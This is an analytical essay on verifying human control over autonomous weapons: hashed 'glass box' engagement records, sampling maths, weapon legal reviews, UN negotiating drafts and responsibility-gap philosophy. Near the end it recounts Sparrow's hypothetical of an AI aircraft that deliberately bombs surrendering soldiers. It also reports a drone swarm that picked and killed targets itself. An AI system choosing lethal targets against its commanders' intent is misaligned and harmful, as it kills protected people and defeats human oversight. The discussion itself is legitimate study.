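NSCAI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". That is still true of proving that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, find no method for verifying AI that compares with the physical measurements nuclear inspectors use. They also doubt that it is time for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as a possible alternative.

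*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years. But those inspections would look for exceptionally powerful new weapons, such as novel weapons of mass destruction, and secrecy and a lack of political will would remain large obstacles. Inspectors in a drone factory could count the drones without learning what software the army would load later.

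Autonomy is also hard to verify because, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes, there is still no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a machine is a fully autonomous weapon. The September 2026 report sets no test procedure either, so two inspectors with complete access to the same drone might still disagree about whether it is one.

An unverifiable treaty would not necessarily be pointless. NSCAI itself urged Washington to seek pledges on nuclear weapons from Russia and China, similar to the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilising. It did not extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used alleged unverifiability as a pretext for rejecting arms control they disliked.

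NSCAI also wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for technical solutions. It suggested, for example, that weapons could produce records of their operation that outsiders could authenticate, and that international inspectors could spot-check these records when they suspected a breach.

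## Proving human control after an attack

The authenticated records that NSCAI suggested in 2021 resemble a scheme that Gubrud and Altmann published in 2013. Since inspectors cannot rule out a hidden autonomous mode, the two physicists proposed checking attacks instead of software. A treaty would require a responsible person to select every target and order every attack, and states would have to keep evidence that somebody had done so. When delegates in Geneva began to question in 2014 whether a ban could be verified, Gubrud and Altmann conceded that a ban on the weapons themselves might be impractical to verify, but replied that a requirement for human control over each use of force might well be verifiable.

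### How the scheme works

Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with a few additions. Taken together, the two versions work like this:

1. The control console stores what the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The two could carry their codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
2. The weapon stores its own data on the attack.
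3. A device on the console, the "glass box", computes a hash of the console's record and stores it with the time of the order to fire. A glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data.
4. Right after the shot, the console's box sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link to the weapon's box, which stores them as well.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically to copy the hashes and check that the boxes work. The state could also collect the hashes on a national server, from which the treaty body would download them.
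6. Months later, the treaty body asks for the full records of certain attacks, computes their hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

The box is called "glass" because its hardware and software are open to everyone. The state keeps the full records in its own "black boxes" until the treaty body asks for them, which Altmann expects to happen after some months but probably not much more than a year. The weapon's software stays closed, so Turkey's refusal to share source code would not rule the scheme out.

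### One attack, with invented times

Suppose a drone armed with a missile has found the radar truck. The times and codes in this example are invented, and the codes are shortened to four characters.

| Time | Event | Evidence in the glass boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:02.0 | The operator marks the truck as the target | None yet |
| 14:07:31.4 | The operator orders the shot | Console: time of the order |
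| 14:07:32.0 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone: time of the shot and hash 52b9 |
| 14:07:33.1 | The console's box hashes its record and sends the result to the drone | Console and drone: hash 7c1e, order at 14:07:31.4 |

The console's time stamp must be earlier than the drone's because an order cannot cause a shot that has already happened. If the drone's box had stored 14:07:31.0, the missile would have left 0.4 seconds before the order, and something other than that order must have fired it. The console's hash in the drone's box also shows that this drone was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack.

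This only works if the clocks are accurate. Here the shot came only 0.6 seconds after the order, so a clock that is one second off could make a lawful attack look autonomous, or the reverse. Drones often get the time from navigation satellites, whose signals an enemy can jam, so inspectors would need to know how far each clock might drift. Even an order given before the shot doesn't prove human control, since an operator could press the button half a second before the drone was going to fire anyway.

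Eight months later, the treaty body asks for the record. The state hands over a file of about 200 megabytes, and the examiners compute its hash, 7c1e. If someone had changed a single bit, perhaps in the code that identifies the commander, the hash might have been e803, which bears no resemblance to 7c1e.

Real hash functions behave this way. The widely used SHA-256 turns the character "0" into a code that begins 5feceb66, and the character "1", which differs from it by one bit in the usual encoding, into a code that begins 6b86b273. The code always has 64 characters, however long the file is. Mittelsteadt's example of a long file is the Book of Genesis, which has almost 40,000 words. He notes that researchers have found weaknesses in some older functions, including ones that reputable standards bodies had supported, but thinks fooling the best current ones could take decades. A treaty would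 still need a procedure for moving to a new function.

A mismatch does not show what changed or why, and either forgery or a failing disk could cause it. States would need to keep several copies in different places, especially since an enemy may bomb the control station. The treaty would also have to limit how many lost records a state could excuse. If it allowed a state to lose 5% of its records, the state could hide that share of its attacks.

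### Weapons destroyed in the attack

A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it hits the target. Altmann therefore proposes that the munition send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes.

This is much weaker evidence than in the missile example, where a forger has to make data from two devices in different places match. Here, a state that has tampered with the station can invent the munition's data too. The munition might also turn towards another vehicle after its last transmission. One partial remedy would be a chip on the munition that signs the final message with a secret key. The station could then not invent that message, as long as the owner could not extract the key.

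Altmann says the rules for these weapons still need to be worked out. They are the most urgent part of the scheme, because Russia and Ukraine have fielded millions of cheap drones, many of them built to crash into their targets.

### How many records to check

A treaty body could not study every attack in a large war, so it would choose some at random. Suppose that a share *f* of a force's attacks had no human decision behind them. A randomly chosen record is then sound with probability 1 − *f*. If the pool is large, *n* records are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

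1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)^*n* must be at most 0.05. The table gives the smallest sample that meets this condition for a hypothetical force that made 50,000 attacks in a year.

| Share without a human decision | Number of such attacks | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 500 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,995 |

The number of records an examiner must check depends mainly on how rare the violations are and very little on the size of the pool. Even if the force had made only 1,000 attacks, finding a 2% share would take 138 records instead of 149. At two hours per record, one person would need seven or eight weeks to examine 149 records, and more than three years to examine the 2,995 needed to find a share of one in a thousand. If a force let its drones decide one attack in a thousand, a body that checked only 149 records would have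 about a 14% chance of finding a violation.

Random checks therefore work well when autonomous attacks are frequent but are likely to miss rare ones. This may be acceptable, since a state gains little militarily from fifty autonomous attacks among 50,000, but one of the fifty could be the attack that hit a bus. So Altmann would also let the treaty body request particular records when it has doubts, for instance about a suspiciously fast reaction or a swarm with too few operators. If one in ten of the suspicious attacks lacked a human decision, checking 29 records would probably be enough to find at least one such attack.

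The formula also assumes that examiners recognise every bad record they examine. If 2% of the records are bad and examiners miss half of those, the sample has to grow from 149 to 299. The formula further assumes that the pool contains every attack, but a state can leave some out.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match and the times are in order, the treaty body knows that someone or something gave an order at the console, that the weapon fired afterwards, and that nobody has changed the file since the hash was stored. Such a record would have helped settle the Kargu-2 dispute in Libya. Gubrud and Altmann list protection against false accusations as one of the main benefits for states.

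But the guarantee depends on who holds the hash and how securely. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the logs that civilian AI agents write about their own actions, accepts a log as fully tamper-evident only if an outsider can check it against something that the logging system did not write, such as an entry by a second party. Both glass boxes are in the suspect state's bases. If inspectors come twice a year and the state can open the boxes undetected, it has up to six months to replace a record and its hash together.

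The remedy is to quickly deposit the hash somewhere the state doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another civilian proposal, would deposit hashes with an outside timestamping service or on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep. Nobody could then rewrite or delete a log after an incident without detection. An army could combine each day's hashes into one and deposit that. Each log entry should also contain the hash of the previous entry, so that removing an entry would break the chain.

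An early hash also doesn't prove that the content is true. *ARC* (2026), which proposes hashed certificates for civilian robots, points out that a hash shows when a certificate existed and that it hasn't been altered, but not that the assessor was competent or the test valid. Similarly, if the drone's camera feed was false, the hash would show only that the recording hasn't been changed since. A state could also let a computer give the order and, during the attack, generate a fake video of hands at a console. To make this harder, the glass box would need its own camera, which inspectors could examine.

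It is also hard to prove who gave the order, as Gubrud and Altmann admit. Someone using a borrowed key would leave the same trace as the key's owner. Software can now write ordinary documents and sign them with a valid key while nobody is present. *A-Tag* (2026) addresses this part of the problem with a device that signs a file's hash only after a sensor has confirmed that a live person is there. On a weapon console, this would make automatic approval more difficult, but *A-Tag* deliberately does not identify the person, so an army would need the identity keys as well. The sensor would also have to withstand tampering by its owner.

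The record is least able to show that the operator understood the situation. If the target was on the screen for three seconds, that is good evidence of automation bias or haste, but a longer time is only weak evidence of understanding. Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Examiners could partly check whether this standard was met, because the record shows what information the console displayed.

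The record also starts too late to capture some errors, because it covers only the period from just before the target is selected until shortly after the order to fire. At Minab, such a record might have shown a properly authorised strike on a naval facility, but not the outdated file and dismissed warnings that came earlier. When software proposes a target, the record should start with the proposal and include any warnings, even if a crewed aircraft carries out the attack.

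### Recording limits instead of orders

The scheme was designed for a stricter rule than most states seem ready to accept. The September 2026 report does not require a human order for each attack, and forces have already used weapons that work without one. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. Glass boxes would have shown a launch but no human order for each attack. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid such attacks, but a looser treaty might allow them.

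The same technology could also work under a treaty that permits some autonomy. The console's box would hash the limits the commander set, and the weapon's box would hash a log of where, when and at what the weapon fired. If a munition is allowed to hunt radars in a square two kilometres wide for thirty minutes, an examiner could check that the commander set those limits before launch and that the strike stayed within them. The commander's time stamp would still have to come before the weapon's, but by minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

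*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that would block any engagement outside the mission plan and keep a chained record of who authorised each engagement and under which legal instrument. The commander and the legal officer would still make the judgements of distinction and proportionality. If the weapon lost contact, it would apply the last version of the rules it had received, within preset limits. The proposal's only demonstration so far is a fictional search-and-rescue exercise, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to later work.

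Gubrud and Altmann accept one exception, for defensive guns that protect people from incoming missiles when a human would react too slowly. These guns would still need an accountable operator and commander. Altmann lists how to fit such guns into the scheme as a subject for further research.

### Jammed links

Under a strict version of the scheme, armed forces could not keep attacking when their communications are jammed. In the 2013 paper, an operator without positive control over the choice of target and the attack must refuse to use the system, so a drone that loses contact before it receives an order may not attack. Commanders will find that hard to accept, but it restricts them less than it used to because Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect.

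The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, is more permissive. It would let a drone that has lost contact carry on against a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but not choose a new one. This seems a reasonable compromise for a tank in open country. It is riskier for a target near a road, since nobody could call off the attack.

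Jamming can also leave gaps in the evidence. If it starts one second after the order, the console's hash never reaches the drone. A drone that returns still has its own record, but if a munition explodes, the only evidence left is the order. A state could blame jamming for gaps that autonomous attacks had caused, so examiners would have to compare units. If the hash exchange is missing from 5% of attacks in most units on a front but from 40% in one, examiners should request that unit's records.

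### Secrecy and cost

According to Gubrud and Altmann, a thief who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the time stamps for each console would show how many attacks a unit made, at what hours and when it stopped. Depositing one combined hash a day would hide most of this while the fighting lasted. An intelligence service could also work out the contents of a very short log by hashing every plausible log until it found a match. Adding a long random number to each short log before hashing prevents this.

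Opening a record is the more sensitive step. Months later, the video no longer reveals where the troops are, but it still shows how good the camera is, which can stay secret for many years. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the state could reveal only selected details. This would not work with a single hash of the whole record, because removing any part changes the hash. The boxes would have to hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately. The state could then show the order and withhold the video, but the examiners would learn only that somebody gave an order, not whether a bus was clearly visible on the screen.

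Altmann considers the cost negligible compared with that of the weapons, arguing that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks and that the necessary software exists and is widely used. Storing the hashes would add little to the cost, because a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and the hashes of a million attacks would fit into 32 megabytes.

Inspecting the boxes on a million drones, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for some ninety inspectors, so the treaty body would have to sample here as well. If 299 randomly chosen boxes are all sound, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered boxes are defective. The expense is also greater relative to the weapon's price for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars than for one that costs millions.

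### Unregistered weapons and armed groups

The scheme requires states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. The easiest way to cheat is to keep some drones off the register and give them no glass box, because a random sample can include only attacks the state has admitted.

Altmann replies that the treaty body should not depend on the boxes alone. He would add exchanges of information about the types of weapon each state holds, inspections of bases, observers at military exercises, witness statements and internet searches. Kallenborn would also use intercepted orders, and would look at a force's doctrine and training to judge whether a claim of autonomous use is plausible. He accepts that checks after the fact will not deter all use, but hopes to strengthen norms and discourage the worst cases.

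Registration would also make the investigators' job easier. Any armed drone without a registered box would be a breach, just as a car without number plates is illegal whoever drives it, so investigators would not have to work out whether a wrecked drone had attacked by itself. They would still have to rule out that the enemy removed the box or planted the drone, and a munition that blows itself to pieces may leave too little wreckage to show whether it had a box.

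Armed groups outside state control would not register their drones or answer requests for records, and no verification scheme between states can change that. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each state outlaw autonomous weapons on its territory and punish anyone who makes or transfers them. Regulating states that supply drones to an allied militia is more practical, because the treaty could make the supplier responsible for the boxes and the records. But a government could avoid this rule by sending ordinary parts and letting the militia assemble them.

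### Proposals since 2024

No armed force is known to have fielded the glass-box scheme, and no trial is publicly known. Altmann wrote in 2024 that it still needed research, development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. Engineers could begin with simulations, but hardware tests would need government help. He points to earlier joint projects on nuclear disarmament, such as one in which Britain and Norway practised checking the dismantling of a warhead.

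Recent proposals call for better records but mostly leave them with the force that made the attack. The U.S. Senate bill would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions detailed enough to review each engagement afterward. It would also require secure logging and a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Defense Department staff with the right clearance could audit the systems, but the bill does not provide for an outside body to hold the hashes.

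The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar duty into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

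International drafts have been weaker. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have been unlawful. It did not require them to keep engagement records or to show anything to outsiders.

*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) describes a tamper-proof box on board a strike drone that stores all sensor data with time stamps and the drone's response to each input. Nobody can alter an entry during the flight. But the box also serves as the drone's command centre, so investigators would have to rely on a record kept by the device they are investigating. The record would help an air force find out why its own drone went wrong, but it would do little to convince an enemy that a human was in control.

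All these designs lack an outsider to hold the hashes, and no treaty body exists to do so. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by voluntarily depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust, which would confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A participating state could release only the records that cleared it, so the arrangement would verify much less than a treaty could. It would, however, show whether the boxes work in a real war, and states would risk exposing only a list of codes.

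## What states disclose, and to whom

Glass boxes would give inspectors evidence about attacks, but other people need different information about these weapons. An operator has to understand a proposed target within seconds. The state's own testers, inspectors, legislators and courts want to know how often the weapon fails and who allowed its use. Other states worry about what might cross their borders, and the public may ask whom the strikes have killed. A ministry can truthfully call its weapon transparent even if it tells one of these audiences everything it needs to know and tells the others nothing.

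### One munition, several audiences

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked states for "understandable human-machine interfaces". For a loitering munition, such an interface might show the operator an image of each proposed target, the features the software matched, the age of the image and any civilian buildings nearby. An operator who notices that the image is six hours old can ask for a new one.

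But the operator sees one target at a time and can't discover that the software often mistakes lorries for radar trucks in heavy rain. Testers could find this out from several thousand trials, but the new screen doesn't help them. A neighbouring state may not know the screen exists. If the army published its complete test results, foreign engineers would learn about the fault, but an operator with ten seconds to decide couldn't use a 300-page report.

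| Audience | Disclosure it can use | Question it can then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A readable screen, the age of the data, known weaknesses | Is this proposal sound? |
| Testers and legal reviewers | Error rates by type of object and weather, software versions | Where does the weapon work well enough? |
| Legislators and courts | Approvals, incident reports, engagement records | Did officials and crews keep the rules? |
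| Other states | Advance notice, observed trials, answers about incidents | Was that drone an attack or an accident? |
| Public | Policies, casualty figures, findings of inquiries | What has the force done, and has anyone answered for it? |

A speaker from Nottingham University gave the expert group definitions that separate two of these needs, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September. "Explainability" meant understanding a system's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions, which helps operators and testers. "Traceability" meant recording, keeping and reconstructing what the system did, which helps investigators. The chair had already removed explainability from the draft. Israel wanted traceability removed too, because it found the standard implied by the word unclear, and the group dropped the term the next day.

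### Inside a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to examine a new weapon while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually lead this legal review, with help from engineers and doctors who understand what the weapon does. They normally work through these questions:

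1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon, as the Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines?
2. Does its normal use cause injuries or suffering that serve no military purpose?
3. Can its users direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
5. Which limits on its use would keep it lawful?

A US Army review from 1990 shows how this works for a simple object. Snipers wanted to use a bullet with a tiny opening at its tip, but an 1899 declaration bans bullets that expand easily in the human body. The reviewing lawyer found the bullet lawful after considering how it behaved on impact and the purpose of the opening, which was to improve accuracy. One review was enough because other bullets of the same design would behave the same way.

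The third question has no single answer for a munition that seeks out radars, because the answer depends largely on what else is in the search area. Reviewers would need error rates for each kind of vehicle in different weather, proof that the stop command works, and a list of the limits a commander can set. They might approve the munition for open desert but forbid it in towns. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico told the expert group that reviews are necessary to identify such conditions in advance. Even then, a commander may need legal advice on each mission, since reviewers can't foresee who will be in the area that day.

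States conduct weapon reviews during procurement, when they also specify how people will interact with the weapon, according to UNODA's web page about a March 2026 event. This is a good time to demand a stop command, because the maker can still add one cheaply. But the reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. In February 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, whose offices review those services' weapons. There is no sign that a weapon review prompted the dismissals, but the lawyers' successors know that they can lose their posts too.

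The protocol has 174 parties, but researchers have usually found review procedures in only about twenty states. Others may have undisclosed ones. The United States, which is not a party, and Sweden have both reviewed their weapons since 1974. No rule requires states to publish the results. The United States has released some reviews, including the one on the snipers' bullet, but most governments publish none, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a state has reviewed a particular weapon.

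### Weapons that change after approval

A drone's software may have a new version every two weeks, or 26 a year. If a full round of tests and legal review takes six weeks, one team can finish eight rounds a year. The other 18 versions must either wait or go into service without a full review.

Reviewers could concentrate on important changes, but they may not recognise an important change without testing it. For example, a test might use 950 pictures of military vehicles and 50 of buses. The old version of the software gets 39 military vehicles and one bus wrong, and the new version gets 25 military vehicles and five buses wrong. The developers report an improvement because the overall error rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, but the error rate for buses has risen from 2% to 10%. With only 50 buses, that rise could be chance, so the reviewers would need a much larger test to tell.

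Software that keeps learning during an operation is harder to review, because two munitions that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a week later. The December draft would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning. But a munition could keep to its assigned area and target type while learning to recognise radar trucks by different features.

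Networks cause a similar problem because, as Sari argued on EJIL: Talk!, states cannot always determine in advance which components will make up an autonomous weapon. Reviewers might have to approve a combination that nobody has assembled yet.

One practical answer is to approve a range of changes in advance, as US regulators already do for medical devices that use AI. The maker describes the changes it plans and the tests each new version must pass, and it needs no new approval while it follows the plan. A plan for a weapon could allow better recognition of known radars but require a new review before the weapon attacks any other type of target. The testers would have to keep their test pictures secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass.

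### Reviews, testing and bias in the September 2026 report

Under the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March that Article 36 already makes reviews a duty, and wanted the second phrase deleted so that the whole section could become binding. By September, "should" had become "must". Turkey then complained that the text borrowed its wording from a protocol Turkey had not joined. The United States proposed deleting "must", and Panama replied that the draft already tied the duty to each state's own obligations.

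The adopted report still includes legal reviews in paragraph 37, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. Turkey's view is that the paragraph binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. If other states share that view, the paragraph adds almost nothing for states that are not party to the protocol.

Delegates disagreed more sharply about modified weapons. The December draft called for a review of any change with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the subparagraph on modifications. Brazil considered the paragraph absolutely central and recalled an earlier American suggestion to cover substantial changes to the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used.

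The United Kingdom pointed out that the draft would have states check whether the modification itself complied with IHL, when they should check how it affected the weapon's ability to be used lawfully. In the example of the buses, the new recognition software breaks no rule by itself, but a munition that carries it may no longer be fit for use near a town.

The December draft called for testing weapons in "realistic simulations" of operational use, and Russia later proposed a shorter sentence with much the same meaning. Neither version specified what result a weapon needed to pass. The United States wanted the paragraphs on testing and bias to state that their purpose was compliance with IHL. That would help testers by requiring them to measure whether a weapon spares civilian vehicles as well as whether it hits military ones. Switzerland was willing to consider this but warned that measures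 on testing and bias may have other uses.

The drafts dealt with automation bias separately from "unintended bias", which includes bias in data. For example, a recognition program trained mostly on pictures of deserts may perform badly in a city. The September draft asked states to mitigate both "as feasible", a qualifier that the United Kingdom and Switzerland feared would weaken the measures. The United States proposed dropping it, the United Kingdom agreed, and the chair removed it. This was a small gain, since the measures were still only things that states "should" do.

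The adopted report did not end these disputes. France still listed reviews of modified systems and the technical side of testing among the unresolved issues.

### Testing offices and civilian-harm staff

A legal review of a weapon depends on reliable test results. In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own programmes, and the director reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors, saying that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department.

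Some duplication is useful because a service that has spent ten years on a weapon is reluctant to hear that it doesn't work. But the Pentagon wants to cut the office's funding while the Senate committee's draft bill would give the office new duties on autonomous weapons.

Civilian-harm specialists tell planners who lives near a target and investigate reports of deaths after a strike. The Pentagon expanded this work in 2022, a year after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Congress then required a permanent centre for it by law. In 2025 the department moved to close the centre. People involved in the internal review of the Minab strike later said that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. Their job included looking for schools near targets, though a fully staffed team might also have missed the school.

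The Pentagon must also send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties. Such figures depend heavily on what a force accepts as evidence. Britain long acknowledged only one civilian death from its air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, while estimating that they had killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. Airwars disputed the civilian figure. The defence ministry relied largely on what it could see from the air, and aerial video seldom shows who is buried under rubble.

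### Legislators in Washington and The Hague

Congress has a more specific right to information about autonomous weapons than most parliaments do. The Pentagon must report its approvals and deployments of these weapons every year until the end of 2029, and the defence committees can question officials in closed session or refuse to fund a programme. But a list of approved weapons doesn't show how they performed in combat. The engagement records and failure reports in the two Senate proposals of June 2026 would provide much of this information if the committees could see them.

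The Dutch constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order. This requirement did little to keep parliament informed after the night of 2 June 2015, when Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, destroyed the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes. Journalists revealed the Dutch role in 2019.

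An independent commission on Hawija reported in January 2025 that parliament had received incorrect and incomplete information, and that the Dutch had depended on allied intelligence they could not fully examine. Soon afterwards, the ministry announced that it had found video from the operation that it had believed lost. For almost ten years, members of parliament had been entitled to answers but had no engagement record to check them against.

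In 2022 a Dutch court held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the defence ministry had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. The ruling gives ministries a good reason to keep records, since they may lose a case if they can't produce them.

### Confidence-building measures between states

States that won't accept inspections may still agree to confidence-building measures, which reassure other governments without limiting anyone's weapons. The mildest such measure is exchanging information on how each state conducts legal reviews. The December draft encouraged this, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Australia convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where government specialists described how their countries conduct these reviews.

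These exchanges can show that a state has a procedure and who takes part in it, but not what the reviewers decided about a real weapon. Participants could learn more if every state reviewed the same hypothetical munition and explained its conclusion. A state that approved the munition for use in towns would reveal a good deal about its standards without exposing secrets.

*Notification* has a precedent in the 1907 convention on submarine mines, which requires states at war to announce the danger zones to shipping as soon as military needs permit. A state could announce the area around an automated air-defence battery so that airliners and fishing boats could keep away. If the battery then shot down an aircraft outside the zone, other states would know that something had gone wrong, but they would not learn from the notice how closely anyone supervised the battery's operation within the zone.

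An incident channel lets officers on both sides talk quickly after an accident. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and signals for warships that met at sea, and their naval officers met annually to discuss incidents. With a similar channel for drones, a government could explain within the hour that one of its aircraft had crossed the border because of a fault. The other side would have no immediate proof, but it could ask for the flight log later. It would stop accepting this explanation if the faults always happened near its radars.

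Observers at military exercises can see whether a stop command works. Under the Vienna Document, European states give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers if there are at least 13,000. The document also sets thresholds for tanks and other heavy weapons, but an exercise with 2,000 small drones and 300 people would probably fall below all of them, so states would need a separate threshold for uncrewed vehicles. Even then, observers would see only the mode the host chose to demonstrate.

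### The case for secrecy, and some replies

Armed forces have good reasons to withhold some of this information. An enemy who learns that heavy rain confuses a munition will move its radars in the rain, and one who learns that the munition searches for thirty minutes will hide them for longer than that. Disclosure can also endanger civilians. If an army announces that its software holds fire near buses, an enemy may park its radars beside them. Companies want to protect training data that took years to collect. Turkey stated for the record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code. Even the developer may know little about how its military customer uses the product.

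These dangers don't justify withholding everything. An account of how an outdated file put a school in Minab on a target list would hardly help Iran defeat American weapons. A ministry can also keep the number of minutes secret while saying that a time limit exists and that crews obeyed it.

Delaying publication solves part of the problem. The glass-box scheme would already hold back engagement records for some months, and test results could be delayed too. If an army replaces its software every two weeks, a report on last year's version may be harmless, unless the faults it describes remain. Legislators would still need earlier, confidential access to the results, because they may have to vote on the weapon before publication.

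Other overseers could also see secret material without publishing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers before inspectors enter a building, as long as it gives them another way to check its compliance. The Dutch committee that oversees the intelligence services reads their secret files and publishes its findings, keeping classified material in separate annexes where necessary. A similar committee could confirm that every autonomous weapon in service had passed a legal review, and report how many had passed only with conditions. A rival government might not trust a committee appointed by the state it oversees, but parliament and the public would know more than they do now.

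A force could also publish totals, such as the number of attacks on targets proposed by software, the share that received a shortened review, and the number of incidents under investigation. Yearly totals for a large force reveal little about tactics, although totals for a single battery might reveal more. A total is hard to interpret unless the ministry explains how it counted, as the British casualty figure shows. Cleared inspectors should be able to take a random sample of the underlying records and count again.

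## The argument that no one is responsible

Suppose a defence ministry discloses everything about the munition that hit a bus. The ministry's lawyers had reviewed the weapon, its testers had reported the error rate honestly, the commander had stayed within the approved limits, and the operator had followed the training. An inquiry might find nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which it seems unfair to hold any person responsible.

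The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*. Makers and operators traditionally bear responsibility for what their machines do, which is fair only if they can predict the machines' behaviour. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its makers may be able to prove that it will eventually work well, but they can't predict which lift it will send to a particular caller. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

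### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this into an argument against weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or to avenge robots the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

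1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, because they neither controlled nor predicted what the aircraft would choose.
3. The commander cannot, because the aircraft chose the target itself.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Armed forces therefore may not use such weapons.

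Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly by appeal to respect. He argues that killing people when nobody accepts responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. A practical reason is that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave no one responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically do so.

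In his view, programmers would be responsible if they were negligent. But if they have warned the buyer that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, the buyer takes on that risk. He compares blaming programmers for what the system later learned to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An army could destroy the machine or dock its pay, but this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so the army would no longer have a reason to send it in a soldier's place.

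Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them, and the adults who send them to fight do not fully control what they do. If an army simply declared the commander responsible, it would risk punishing the commander for something outside their control.

The aircraft in this story is very different from a loitering munition that mistakes a bus for a radar truck. Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose commanders are responsible for stray shells. His argument in its original form therefore applies to few weapons in service, if any, although campaigners have since used it more broadly. He also sees a related problem in decision-support systems. If a fighter pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe and the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot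 is responsible, even though a person made the final decision.

### The commander's gamble

The premise about the commander has attracted the most criticism. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and defines control strictly. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen in those situations without the order.

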